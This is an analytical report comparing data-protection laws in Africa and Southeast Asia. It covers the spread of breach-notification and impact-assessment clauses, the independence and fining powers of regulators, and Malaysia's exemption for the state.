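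Third-generation clauses appear less consistently. Cottier and Greenleaf find them mainly in recent laws, such as those of Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda, and recently updated ones, such as Benin's. The most common are strong powers for authorities, stronger consent, protection for biometric and genetic data, and breach notification to the authority. Data protection by design and the right to be forgotten are less common. Clauses that come only from the GDPR appear "here and there", most often breach notification to the people affected, data portability, turnover-based fines and data protection officers. Many African laws also keep the older system of prior declaration or permission.

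### The survival rate

The formula for the survival rate is:

survival rate = laws that contain the clause ÷ laws drafted with a template that contained it

If ten legislatures work from a template with a breach clause and six of the resulting laws include one, the rate is 60%. A weakened clause still counts as present, so the rate doesn't measure how many laws kept the clause intact.

In Africa, the SADC model law includes breach notification, but the ECOWAS act does not. Cottier and Greenleaf trace the idea from a Californian law of 2003 to the drafts of the GDPR and then to Article 33 of the SADC model law. The ECOWAS act dates from 2010, two years before the European Commission proposed the GDPR. *Comparing African Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf and Cottier, 2020) describes the later African model laws as improvements on the ECOWAS standards.

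Cottier and Greenleaf sort the 35 national laws by region, with 11 in the SADC group and 12 in the ECOWAS group. (The second group includes Mauritania, which is not an ECOWAS member.) Counting the countries they name gives these results:

| Clause | In the SADC model? | SADC group | In the ECOWAS act? | ECOWAS group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Yes | 11 of 11 | Yes | 12 of 12 |
| Access | Yes | 9 of 11 | Yes | 12 of 12 |
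| Security | Yes | 10 of 11 | Yes | 12 of 12 |
| Limited collection | Yes | 10 of 11 | Yes | 12 of 12 |
| Breach notification | Yes | 7 of 11 | No | 3 of 12 |

Breach notification has an apparent survival rate of 64% in the SADC group. The ECOWAS template has no breach-notification clause, so the 25% of laws in the ECOWAS group that contain one serve as a baseline. That share would be 33% with Burkina Faso, which is in Greenleaf's 2018 breach list but not in the 2022 one. Most of the difference of 39 percentage points between the two groups could have causes other than the SADC model.

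Four of the 11 laws are too old to belong in the calculation. Five SADC states already had privacy laws when the model came out in 2013, according to Hogan Lovells' *Overview of data protection laws in Africa*. Mauritius has since replaced its law, but the 2022 comparison still includes Seychelles' Act of 2003, Angola's and Lesotho's of 2011, and South Africa's of 2013, which began as a bill in 2009. Without those four, the rate is five out of seven, or 71%. With only seven laws, each one changes the rate by 14 points.

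The date of each law matters even more. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and from then on any drafter could take a breach clause directly from it. Splitting the laws at the start of 2017, by the date of the version in force in 2022, gives this:

| Date of the law or its last major revision | SADC group with a breach clause | ECOWAS group with a breach clause |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2017 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
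| 2017 or later | 5 of 5 | 2 of 7 |

Madagascar and Malawi passed their laws in 2015 and 2016, after the SADC model but too early for the GDPR to have much influence, and neither law has a breach clause. All five SADC laws from 2017 onwards (Mauritius, Botswana, Zambia, Zimbabwe and eSwatini) have one, which suggests that the GDPR did more than the SADC model to spread breach clauses.

But the GDPR can't be the whole explanation either, since most of the recent ECOWAS laws lack the clause. Language may account for some of the remaining difference. Across the two groups, eight of the 11 countries that legislate in English have a breach clause, compared with two of the other 12, where legislators mostly work in French or Portuguese. This gap of 56 percentage points is wider than the one between the regions. French-speaking drafters also had an older text to copy from. Cottier and Greenleaf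 trace one sentence of Senegal's 2008 law into seven other countries' statutes.

Language and region overlap too much to separate their effects with only 23 laws. Nine of the 11 SADC countries legislate in English, compared with two of the 12 in the ECOWAS group. In the rest of Africa, seven of 12 laws (58%) have a breach clause, close to the SADC group's 64%. Some of those countries had model laws of their own, but Algeria and Egypt, which belong to neither SADC nor ECOWAS, also have the clause. On this evidence, ECOWAS is the unusual group, and the SADC model may have added little.

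### Which template did the drafters use?

The sources disagree about how many national laws drew on the regional templates. MISA credits the SADC model with informing most laws in its region, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms* describes Africa's regional economic communities as having had "historically minimal influence on national laws". A survival rate for the model's clauses should therefore cover nearly all the SADC laws passed since 2013 if MISA is right, but perhaps only one or two if the Forum is. Zimbabwe's law, whose drafters worked from the model, would be among them, but so few laws can't give a useful rate.

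Attribution is harder still because the templates share sources. The EU funded the ITU project that helped to write the SADC model, and the model's breach clause follows the same European drafts that later became the GDPR. A Zambian breach clause could therefore come from those drafts through either the SADC model or the GDPR, and identical wording would not show which one the drafters used. Drafting papers, committee reports and interviews could, but the clause counts use none of these.

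Old clauses are as hard to credit to the regional templates as new ones. All 23 laws in the two groups include a right of correction, but the templates took that right from European texts that national drafters could read for themselves. Its 100% survival rate therefore does not show that any of these countries needed a regional template to include it.

### What counts as having a clause

Nearly all these figures come from reading statutes and marking each clause as present or absent. Cottier and Greenleaf warn that their comparison is textual. Researchers can compare dozens of countries this way, but a law that requires every organisation to report every breach within three days gets the same mark as one that covers only serious breaches and sets no deadline.

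Data Protection Africa, an online tracker of African laws, uses a finer scale. It marks a breach duty as "Partial" if the law has exceptions or qualifications. It separately records whether the law sets a deadline, and a phrase like "within a reasonably practicable period" does not count as one. Applying these rules would change the results a good deal. The GDPR requires organisations to tell the people affected only when a breach is likely to put them at high risk, so even the EU's clause would count as "Partial".

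Two laws can also use the same name for different duties. Negri-Ribalta and colleagues give the example of the right to be forgotten, which requires different things of organisations in Chile and in the EU. A law can also lack a clause but achieve part of its effect through a provision with another name, as Benin's does with the burden of proof.

Coders make mistakes and judgement calls, as the mismatched lists show. Raji used three independent researchers to examine enforcement provisions in 20 African laws, which makes individual errors easier to catch. Nieuwesteeg relied on a law firm's summaries. He gave the Philippines no credit for an authority because the government had not yet set up the one its law provided for. Whether an authority has been set up is worth recording, but it is a matter of practice, and the rest of his study measures the text of laws.

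Greenleaf made the opposite choice in his 2018 table. He lists Angola, Brazil, Guinea and Mauritania among the countries whose authorities could make binding decisions and impose sanctions. Another slide in the same presentation shows that none of the four had yet appointed an authority.

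## Duties to assess risk and report breaches

Kenya and Vietnam both require impact assessments, but a company in Kenya must submit its assessment 60 days before it starts using the data, while a company in Vietnam has until 60 days after it starts.

### Impact assessment in four countries

Kenya requires an organisation to assess any use of data that is "likely to result in high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Section 31 of Kenya Law's *Data Protection Act* of 2019 requires the organisation to describe what it plans to do, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and its measures against them. The organisation also decides whether the risk is high enough to require an assessment. Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* of 2021 limit that discretion by naming ten kinds of high-risk processing, such as any use of biometric data.

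Kenya's Data Commissioner may respond to an organisation's report with advice or recommendations. If the Commissioner does not respond within 60 days, the report counts as approved under the regulations and the organisation may go ahead. An office with too few staff to read the reports would therefore approve all of them by default.

Vietnam's law, in force since January 2026, requires an assessment whatever the level of risk. Under Article 21, in the English translation from LuatVietnam (2025), organisations that control personal data must carry it out once and then keep it up to date. State agencies and micro-enterprises are exempt, and small firms and start-ups may opt out for five years. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, the business exemptions do not cover firms that sell data-processing services, handle sensitive data directly, or process the data of 100,000 people or more.

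Vietnamese organisations send these dossiers to the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity and high-tech crime department, named as the responsible body in the ministry's list of new procedures, *Thủ tục hành chính mới ban hành* (2026). Under Decree 356, which implements the law, the department has 15 days to pass or fail a dossier. If it fails, the organisation has 30 days to complete it. The department can suspend transfers of data abroad on grounds of national defence or security, but the assessment rules give it no similar power over risky processing inside Vietnam.

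Like Kenya's law, Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 requires an assessment when data processing is high-risk, and it lists seven examples of such processing. The article on assessments does not require companies to file the result with anyone, and it leaves further rules to a government regulation. That regulation was still a draft in October 2024, when the law's two-year transition period ended.

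Morocco's 2009 law has no assessment clause. The supervisory authority introduced one in a December 2020 decision, as Iheanyi Nwankwo and Nelson Otieno report in their chapter of *African Data Protection Laws* (Atuguba, Hennemann and colleagues, 2024).

| Country | Trigger in the statute | Who sees the result | Power to stop the activity under the assessment rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Likely high risk | Commissioner, 60 days before the start | Advice and recommendations; silence counts as approval |
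| Vietnam | Any processing, with exemptions by type of organisation | Ministry department, up to 60 days after the start | Only for transfers abroad that threaten defence or security |
| Indonesia | Potentially high risk | Nobody outside the company | None |
| Morocco | No duty | Not applicable | None |

Vietnam's duty reaches more organisations than Kenya's, but it reaches them later, when a system may already be running and expensive to change.

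None of the African regional texts explicitly requires an assessment. Nwankwo and Otieno find that the closest is the SADC model law, which requires organisations to consider risk as part of keeping data secure. Kenya's clause therefore adds to the regional templates, and its wording and structure follow the GDPR. It omits the GDPR's provision on seeking the views of the people affected and extends the duty to contractors that process data for others. However, the Act's phrase "controller or data processor" leaves unclear which of them has to act.

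Nwankwo and Otieno use a loose standard in their table of African assessment duties. For countries including Ghana and Lesotho, they infer a duty from general data-security clauses, which do not necessarily require anyone to examine a project before it starts. They also include Tunisia because it signed Convention 108+, although the convention does not yet bind it.

### What happened to the assessments

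The first serious case under Section 31 was against the Kenyan government, which had begun rolling out a digital identity card, the Huduma Card, without an impact assessment. The NGO Katiba Institute sued, and in October 2021 the High Court quashed the rollout for breaching the section, according to Lawyers Hub. Although the identity scheme was older than the Act, the court held that the government still had to carry out an assessment, because the duty follows from the constitutional right to privacy.

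This was a strong ruling, but the question of fact was easy because the judge had to establish only that no assessment existed, and did not need to evaluate an assessment's quality.

There is little evidence of ordinary practice in Kenya. Nwankwo and Otieno name three organisations that had carried out or begun assessments: the ICT ministry (for the identity scheme), the electricity company Kenya Power, and Stima Sacco, a savings cooperative. They credit Kenya with a growing culture of compliance, but their evidence is mainly the regulator's guidance notes, templates and new departments. They acknowledge that organisations are often unwilling to assess risks unprompted. Outsiders can't easily check whether companies carry out assessments, because companies do not have to publish their reports.

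According to a single official, a compliance expert at the Ministry of Public Security, foreign-invested companies in Vietnam generally file assessments of their data transfers abroad, but fewer than 20% of the dossiers meet the standard. Index.vn's *Less than 20 percent of cross-border personal data impact assessments meet standards* (2026) reports the expert's explanation that some companies treat the exercise as a formality. Many also cannot work out from the ministry's written comments what they need to change, so the ministry may be partly at fault.

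The best evidence that assessments can work comes from the Netherlands. Nwankwo and Otieno describe how the Dutch justice ministry commissioned an assessment of Microsoft's office software. It found that Microsoft had treated diagnostic data as non-personal even though the data included file names and e-mail subject lines, and Microsoft changed the product. Google also changed its rival software after an assessment found ten high risks. In both cases a large customer ordered the study and could have taken its business elsewhere, a pressure that is absent when a company assesses its own product.

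### Where drafting weakens the duty

An assessment duty with a high threshold excludes most organisations. India's 2023 Act requires regular assessments only from "significant data fiduciaries", which the government designates, as Bird, Ganesan and Li explain in *Asia's privacy laws are maturing*. A legislature can therefore pass an assessment duty that applies to no organisation until the government designates one.

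If a law doesn't require companies to file their assessments, as in Indonesia, the regulator has to know that a project exists before it can ask for the assessment. A company can also write it after a complaint arrives, and the regulator may struggle to prove that the company did so.

Leaving detail to later regulations is riskier for some clauses than for others. It left Indonesian companies with a duty but no final rules on how to carry it out. In South Africa and Uganda, the statutes only implied an assessment duty, and later regulations made it explicit. But Uganda's regulations, unlike Kenya's Act, still do not require organisations to assess risks to people's rights and freedoms.

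Consequences for a poor assessment are the hardest part to find. Kenya's Section 31 sets no penalty for a superficial report. Vietnam's authority can consider a fine if an organisation does not complete its dossier on time, and Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam's Decree 330* (2026) covers a new decree on data-protection penalties. But a fine for an incomplete dossier would not apply to a company that describes a dangerous project accurately and then goes ahead with it.

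### Breach notification from California to Kenya

California's breach law took effect in July 2003. It made businesses tell residents when an unauthorised person acquired certain unencrypted data about them, such as a name together with a social security number. The business did not have to judge whether anyone would suffer harm. The law set no fixed deadline until California added a 30-day limit in 2026, and at first it did not require businesses to report breaches to any public authority.

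The EU applied breach reporting to telecoms companies in 2009 and to everyone through the GDPR. It made the supervisory authority the main recipient of reports and added a risk test. The European Commission's 2012 proposal set a 24-hour deadline, which became 72 hours in the final text, so the clause was already somewhat weaker when other countries copied it.

Kenya's clause shows that the duty to report breaches spread by routes other than the one Cottier and Greenleaf trace from California through Europe to the SADC model. The clause applies when an unauthorised person has "accessed or acquired" data, a phrase that also appears in South Africa's 2013 Act. The South African clause echoes California's in allowing for "the legitimate needs of law enforcement". Kenya's drafters also seem to have copied a cross-reference from the South African Act. They made the duty to tell the people affected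 "subject to subsection (3)", which is where the South African Act deals with delays. In Kenya Law's text, subsection (3) is about contractors and the rule on delays is in subsection (4).

The 72-hour deadline in the same clause matches the GDPR's, but the definition of harm appears to come from Singapore. Kenya's Act requires notice only where there is a "real risk of harm", which the 2021 regulations define by type of data. A breach meets this test if it exposes someone's name or identity number along with a listed item, such as their salary, their debts or treatment for certain illnesses. The list closely follows the one in Singapore's breach regulations of the same year. In several places, Kenya Law's version still uses Singapore's term, "the individual", where Kenyan law normally uses "the data subject".

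This clause draws on more than one template, so it would be hard to count in any survival rate. Borrowing from Singapore also improved it in one respect, because a company can look up whether it has to report a leak, as it could under California's original law, instead of estimating how much harm the leak might do.

### The same 72 hours, with different triggers

Breach reporting is now the norm in Asia, usually within 72 hours, but Bird and colleagues find notable differences in what companies must report. Five laws show how much requirements can vary even when the deadlines are similar.

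| Law | Deadline for telling the authority | Threshold | When the people affected must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR (2016) | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Any breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | If the risk to them is high |
| Kenya (2019) | 72 hours after becoming aware | Real risk of harm, defined by type of data | Same threshold, with exceptions such as encrypted data |
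| Singapore (2020 amendments, in force 2021) | Three days after concluding that the breach is notifiable | Significant harm, or at least 500 people affected | If significant harm is likely, with exceptions |
| Malaysia (2024 amendments, in force 2025) | "As soon as practicable"; 72 hours in guidelines | None in the Act; significant harm or more than 1,000 people in guidelines | If significant harm is likely |
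| Vietnam (2025) | 72 hours after detecting a violation | Possible harm to security, public order or a person's life, health, honour, dignity or property | For some financial and biometric data; a later decree adds more |

Singapore's three-day deadline for reporting a breach starts later than the EU's 72-hour deadline. The company must first assess the breach, and the regulator's guidance generally allows up to 30 days for this. The three days start only when the company concludes that the breach is notifiable, so it could take a month to report and still meet the deadline.

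Malaysia's legislators let the regulator set the deadline for reporting data breaches. The regulator's guidelines changed the Act's "as soon as practicable" to 72 hours, which made the duty firmer, but they also weakened it by adding a harm threshold, absent from the Act, for reports to the regulator.

Vietnam's clause differs most because it requires companies to report violations of data-protection rules, not leaks as such. A company that reports a violation may be admitting to an offence, which gives it a reason to stay quiet. A company that suffers a leak despite following the rules could argue that it has nothing to report. The implementing decree also requires companies to notify the people concerned, according to EY's *Legal alert March 2026* (2026).

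Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Global norms and regional innovation*, call borrowing from the GDPR in Southeast Asia "selective translation". The term fits these clauses well, because the 72-hour deadline has spread with little change while the laws differ on when it begins and what harm makes a breach reportable.

### Officers and records

Countries differ on which organisations need a data protection officer. Singapore requires every organisation it regulates to designate at least one person. Vietnam requires organisations to appoint qualified staff or hire outsiders, with the same small-business exemptions as its assessment duty. An employee who takes the role there needs a degree, two years' relevant experience and training. Malaysia's guidelines limit the duty to larger or riskier operations, such as those that process the data of more than 20,000 people. India applies it to organisations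 that the government designates as significant.

Kenya's drafters kept most of the GDPR's clause on data protection officers but made the appointment optional. Section 24 has close equivalents of the EU's three triggers: being a public body, regularly monitoring people, and doing work centred on sensitive data. An organisation that meets any of them "may" appoint an officer, whereas the GDPR says it "shall". The section still lists tasks that the officer "shall" carry out.

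Indonesia's 2022 law had a similar problem. It joined three conditions for appointing an officer with "and", which suggested that a company had to appoint one only if it met all three. The Constitutional Court changed the word to "and/or" in 2025, so a company that meets any one condition must now appoint an officer.

The GDPR's accountability rules require a general record of processing, with a partial exemption for smaller organisations. Indonesia requires companies to record all their processing, while Kenya requires records of particular events, including transfers abroad and breaches. In Vietnam, the assessment dossier serves much of the same purpose, since it must include contracts, internal policies and a diagram of how data moves.

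Breach records are especially useful because they let a regulator check decisions not to report. The GDPR requires companies to document every breach, and Kenya Law's text requires them to record the facts, the effects and their response. Without such records, an inspector would have very little evidence of a breach that a company wrongly judged harmless.

### Do visible duties last better?

Breach notification has spread much further than mandatory impact assessment, possibly because failures to comply are easier to detect. If stolen records turn up for sale and the regulator has received no notice, the failure to report is fairly plain. Identifying a careless risk assessment requires reading it and knowing the project.

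But breach notification is also more than a decade older than the GDPR's assessment duty, so legislators have had longer to copy it. It probably costs companies less too, since they pay for a notice only after a breach. The clause counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. Data protection officers are also a problem for the theory, because anyone can see whether a company has appointed one, yet Kenya's drafters made the post optional.

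The theory is better at explaining how a duty works after it becomes law. Kenya's High Court could act on a missing assessment, and foreign companies in Vietnam generally file their dossiers, though most are inadequate. In both countries, the requirement to produce a document was much easier to enforce than the thinking that was supposed to go into it. Breach notification is similarly hard to enforce when companies must judge harm for themselves, so Kenya's list of data types may matter more than its 72-hour deadline.

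## Supervisory authorities, powers and fines

Breach reports and impact assessments are of little use unless someone reads them and can act on them. Legislators rarely leave out the authority meant to do this. In 2018, about 90% of countries with data privacy laws had a separate one on paper. But countries often weaken the authority by putting it under a minister, capping its fines at a trivial sum or never appointing anyone to run it.

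### What independence requires

Early templates gave national drafters little guidance on independence. According to Abdulrauf's *Independence of data protection authorities in Africa*, the first international text to require an independent authority was a set of non-binding UN guidelines from 1990. The EU's 1995 directive demanded "complete independence" without defining it, and Abdulrauf thinks some countries copied the requirement without understanding what it involved. Independence has since become standard in the templates. *Policy Strategy Working Group 1* (2021), a report by the Global Privacy Assembly, an international network of regulators, found that eight of ten international frameworks referred to it.

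Greenleaf reviewed the standards that existed before the GDPR and found five common attributes of an independent authority:

- Legislation creates it, so the government cannot abolish it by decree.
- It can investigate and report without anyone's permission.
- Its head serves a fixed term.
- The government can remove the head only for defined reasons, such as serious misconduct.
- It reports directly to parliament or the public.

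The seven less common attributes included a budget set independently of the executive and appointment by the legislature. Budget independence probably deserves a higher place, because a government can leave a commissioner in office for a full term with no money to investigate anyone. Article 52 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) goes further than the older standards by requiring a separate public budget and letting the authority choose its own staff.

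Convention 108+ also requires an authority to have powers to investigate and issue decisions, but the authority does not always have to impose fines itself. Under the Council of Europe's explanatory report, it may propose a penalty for a court to impose if the country's legal system has no administrative sanctions. Courts must also be able to overturn the decisions of an independent authority.

### What 20 African laws provide

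*An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws* (Raji, Wilder and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of enforcement clauses. Of the 38 African countries that had data-protection laws in March 2024, it covers the 20 whose laws were available in English. Three researchers read each law separately and marked each type of provision as "Yes" or "Not mentioned".

| Provision | Laws that contain it, out of 20 | Unclear |
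|---|---|---|
| Supervisory authority | 20 | 0 |
| Financial penalties, from the authority or a court | 20 | 0 |
| Criminal penalties | 20 | 0 |
| Registration with the authority, or notification to it | 20 | 0 |
| Administrative sanctions | 17 | 3 |
| Right to sue for compensation | 13 | 3 |
| Compliance audits | 10 | 1 |

The researchers measured how far they agreed with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance:

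kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers' kappa was 0.35 in the first round. After they discussed their differences and decided to count only explicit provisions, it rose to 0.77 in the second. The second score is respectable, but it followed a discussion, so it doesn't show that three people working alone would agree. The first score suggests that enforcement clauses are hard to classify even for people with legal training.

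The perfect score for supervisory authorities is less impressive than it looks, because a law earned a "Yes" whether it created a new body or gave the job to an existing government agency, and the test did not cover tenure or budgets. Raji and colleagues count 16 countries with independent authorities and four that used existing bodies (Rwanda, Eswatini, Zimbabwe and Malawi). The count of 16 must be too high, because it includes Côte d'Ivoire, where the telecoms regulator enforces the law, according to one of the study's own examples.

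The figure for administrative sanctions also covers very different powers, since a law qualified if the authority could issue a warning, order a company to stop, withdraw a permission or impose a fine. In at least five of the 20 countries (Lesotho, Mauritius, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe), fines require a criminal conviction, so the authority can fine a company without a prosecution in at most 15. Zimbabwe's regulator has to ask a court to act against practices that break the data-protection principles.

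All 20 laws include criminal penalties, and some are severe. In Lesotho and Eswatini, if a court imposes a prison sentence on a company, its chief executive may have to serve it. But a prosecution usually needs a willing prosecutor and stronger proof than an administrative fine does, so a law that relies on criminal penalties may leave the regulator little it can do alone.

### Regulators inside the government

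In Malaysia, a minister appoints the Personal Data Protection Commissioner. Under the 2010 Act, the Commissioner is responsible to the minister and must follow any general directions the minister gives. Malaysia's authority therefore has a statutory basis and real functions but fails the test of freedom from instruction.

The Vietnamese department that checks companies' assessment dossiers is part of the Ministry of Public Security, which also runs the police. Investigating the ministry's own use of personal data would be much harder for the department than investigating a company's. Le and colleagues find that Southeast Asia's six main economies have widely adopted European rules on consent and individual rights, but that institutional models remain contested.

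A regulator inside an existing agency can still enforce the law. In 2023 Eswatini's communications commission fined the country's motor vehicle accident fund, a public body, 150,000 emalangeni (about $8,000). It is harder to know whether the commission would fine a powerful ministry.

### Laws without a regulator

Indonesia's 2022 data-protection law requires an authority but leaves the president to create it by regulation. Four years later, the authority still did not exist. Officials drafted the regulation between late 2022 and 2024, and the president gave permission to proceed in March 2025. A committee of ministries then discussed the draft until September, and legal review began in October.

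The draft finally became public in February 2026. By March it was waiting for the president's approval, according to the law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners' *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates* (2026). On 4 November, an official similarly said that the text was final and had gone to the president (Harian Jogja, *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi*, 2026). In the meantime, a directorate of the communications ministry oversees the law (Chambers, *Doing Business In*, 2026).

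The government promises that the new authority will be independent. A deputy communications minister said in July that it would not operate under the ministry (*Pemerintah Siapkan Lembaga Independen Pelindungan Data Pribadi*, 2026). The draft only partly supports this. As Assegaf Hamzah & Partners summarize it, the agency would report to the president through the ministry, though the ministry would not supervise its operations. The president would appoint its head and could assign it extra functions, and its first staff would come from the ministry. The firm's summary mentions neither a fixed term for the head nor any limits on dismissal.

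A future president could also rewrite the agency's rules without parliament's approval. Even once the agency exists, it may therefore fall short of the standards Greenleaf found were common before the GDPR.

The delay also affects other clauses. The government has now issued the detailed rules that companies were still waiting for when the transition period ended in 2024, and they take effect on 16 January 2027. But according to *Indonesia sets detailed data protection rules, but enforcement gaps remain* (Kurniawan, 2026), parts of the rules on impact assessments and transfers abroad depend on the missing authority.

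Indonesian courts have applied the law without waiting for a regulator. By March 2026, the law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners had found at least 23 criminal cases, seven civil cases and six constitutional court decisions involving it. The three criminal cases the firm describes concern people who misused identity details, sold stolen employee data or reactivated someone's dormant account. Prosecutors can handle cases like these, but they are much less likely to spend months investigating whether a large company keeps data for too long or has assessed its risks properly.

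Thailand's parliament passed the Personal Data Protection Act in 2019, and most of it was due to apply from May 2020. The government postponed the Act's duties twice, finally to June 2022, and appointed the members of the supervisory committee only a few months before that date.

Some African governments have waited much longer. Abdulrauf, citing a 2020 paper by Greenleaf and Cottier, reports that 15 of the 32 African countries with data-protection laws had not set up or appointed an authority. Lesotho's Act of 2011 provides for a Data Protection Commission, but more than a decade later the government had still not appointed one. Raji and colleagues nevertheless record a "Yes" for Lesotho's authority, which is correct under their method.

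These delays are a convenient way to weaken a law, because a government can leave posts empty without having to persuade parliament to repeal anything or defend a weaker clause in public. Lack of money and slow administration can also leave posts empty, so vacancies don't prove bad faith.

### An authority that works

Kenya is a better example. The president appoints the Data Commissioner with parliament's approval, from candidates selected by the Public Service Commission. The Commissioner serves a single six-year term and so does not need to please the government to win reappointment. The first Commissioner took office in November 2020, a year after parliament passed the Act. Within about two years, the office had fined the phone maker Oppo 5 million shillings (roughly $40,000) for ignoring its orders.

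The Kenyan Commissioner's record against the state is less clear. An NGO, not the Commissioner, brought the case that stopped the government's digital identity card. South Africa's Information Regulator offers stronger evidence of independence, because in 2023 it fined the justice department 5 million rand (about $270,000). But it can be slow. After a breach at the credit bureau TransUnion became public in March 2022, the regulator took about two years to finish its investigation and issue an enforcement notice.

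### Maximum fines and actual fines

The most important part of a fine clause may be whether it sets the maximum at the higher or the lower of two amounts. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Kenya's Section 63 sets the maximum at 5 million shillings or 1% of annual turnover, "whichever is lower", so the fine can't exceed 5 million shillings however large the company is.

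Under the Kenyan formula, a company with a turnover of 100 million shillings faces a maximum fine of 1 million. The maximum rises with turnover until it reaches 5 million shillings, at a turnover of 500 million, and stays the same for all larger companies. Raji and colleagues quote the clause in full but later compare it to the GDPR's as if only the currency and percentage differed, although the choice between "higher" and "lower" matters far more for large companies.

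The table applies several laws to an imaginary company that earns $1 billion a year, all of it in the country concerned. Dollar figures are approximate.

| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum for the $1 billion company | A large fine actually imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $40 million | €1.2 billion, Meta, 2023 |
| Singapore | S$1 million or, for larger companies, 10% of local turnover if higher | $100 million | S$750,000, a public health IT provider, 2019, under the older S$1 million limit |
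| Indonesia | 2% of annual revenue | $20 million | None from the planned authority, which did not exist in November 2026 |
| South Africa | 10 million rand | $600,000 | 5 million rand, justice department, 2023 |
| Thailand | 5 million baht per violation | $150,000 per violation | 7 million baht for several violations, a retailer, 2024 |
| Kenya | 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | $39,000 | 5 million shillings, Oppo, 2022 |

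For this company, Indonesia's maximum fine is more than 500 times Kenya's, but Kenya has a regulator that collects fines. Thailand's maximum is also modest, and its regulator imposed more than 5 million baht in the 2024 case only by penalising several violations together. That case came five years after parliament passed the law.

These examples show that a regulator can quickly reach a low limit on fines. Kenya's regulator imposed the maximum fine in the Oppo case, and could not have imposed a larger one even if the company had behaved much worse. The examples can't show how often regulators act or how often companies pay.

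The largest African penalty that Raji and colleagues report is the $220 million that Nigeria's consumer-protection agency imposed on Meta in 2024. They contrast it with other African penalties, which averaged less than $1 million. Because a consumer agency imposed the penalty, partly for breaches of consumer law, it is weak evidence that African data-protection clauses can produce fines of this size. It may be better evidence of the advantages of giving data-protection enforcement to an agency with broader powers.

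For a large company, an order to stop can cost much more than a fine. In 2023 Côte d'Ivoire's telecoms regulator ordered Yango, a ride-hailing app, to be deactivated in a case about recording conversations inside vehicles. Comparing only maximum fines would also understate the strength of Malawi's law. Malawi's authority can fine a company only 20 million kwacha, about $11,500 at 2024 rates, but it can also order the company to account for the profits it made from a violation and to compensate the people affected. Nigeria and Somalia also have provisions on profits from violations.

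### Do weak authorities grow stronger?

A government might reasonably start with a small regulator and low fines, then strengthen both once companies have learned the rules. Several countries have done something like this:

- Singapore passed amendments in 2020 that replaced its flat S$1 million limit with one that can reach 10% of a company's local turnover. The higher limit took effect in 2022.
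- Malaysia's 2024 amendments raised the maximum fine for breaking the data-protection principles from 300,000 to 1 million ringgit, and the maximum prison term from two years to three.
- The Philippines passed its law in 2012 but did not set up its National Privacy Commission until 2016. The commission issued rules for administrative fines in 2022, with a limit of 5 million pesos for a single act.
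- Angola's agency started work eight years after the law, but in 2023 it fined the mobile operator Africell $150,000.

Weak regulators are sometimes strengthened later, so counting the clauses in the first version of a law can understate the enforcement that eventually develops. But most of these changes concern fines and how active regulators are, not their independence. Malaysia's Commissioner still answers to a minister, and Singapore's regulator is still part of a government agency. Governments have less reason to resist higher fines, which cost them nothing and may bring in revenue, than an independent regulator that can embarrass them.

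South Korea is the best counterexample. Its 2020 reforms made the Personal Information Protection Commission a central government agency with its own enforcement powers and gave it responsibilities previously held by other parts of the government. In 2025 the commission fined SK Telecom about 135 billion won, nearly $100 million, over a data breach. Korea had strong reasons for the reforms, including its wish for an EU adequacy decision, and a government without such reasons may never make a similar change.

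The African figures are less encouraging. Raji and colleagues identify seven countries out of 38 (18%) that have amended their data-protection laws: Cabo Verde, Seychelles, Burkina Faso, Mauritius, Gabon, Mali and Niger. They do not report whether the amendments strengthened the supervisory authority. Many of the other laws are too new for a revision to be likely, so 18% is a poor estimate of how many will eventually change.

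There is also a selection problem, because the countries that strengthen their laws may be the ones that least needed to. A working regulator discovers gaps in its powers and can ask parliament to fill them. Burkina Faso, which set up Africa's first data-protection authority in 2007, is on the list of seven. Lesotho had no commission to make the case for an amendment, and it is not on the list.

A country can also lose independent oversight. Mexico's data-protection authority, INAI, belonged to the Global Privacy Assembly group that in 2021 studied what makes regulators independent. Mexico abolished INAI in March 2025 and gave its data-protection work to a government ministry, although it had joined the 2001 protocol to Convention 108, which requires authorities to act with complete independence.

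## Who is covered: state exemptions, foreign firms and cross-border transfers

Malaysia's data-protection Act does not apply to the Malaysian government, which may well hold more personal data than any company in the country. The regulator therefore cannot enforce the Act's duties on consent, security, accuracy and access against the government, and the higher fines that parliament set in 2024 for breaking those duties do not apply to it either.

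### Exemptions for the state

Section 3 of Malaysia's *Personal Data Protection Act 2010* reads: "This Act shall not apply to the Federal Government and State Governments." Section 2 also limits the Act to personal data "in respect of commercial transactions", so repealing section 3 would not be enough to extend the Act to a welfare ministry, whose files mostly have nothing to do with commerce.

The exemption covers some very large collections of data, including Padu, a national database that combines records from many departments into a socio-economic profile of every household. According to Newswav's *Padu unbound by Personal Data Protection Act*, the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament in 2024 that the Act regulates commercial transactions and so does not bind Padu. He added that governments are still responsible for the data they handle, but the Commissioner cannot enforce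 this responsibility under the Act.

The exact scope of Malaysia's government exemption is unclear. The law firm Azmi & Associates, in *Malaysian Personal Data Protection Act 2010*, found no court decision on whether "government" includes government agencies. Parliament did not settle the question in the 2024 amendments, which left the exemption unchanged. A commentator in The Malaysian Insight's *Govt still exempt from data protection law* expressed "huge disappointment" at this.

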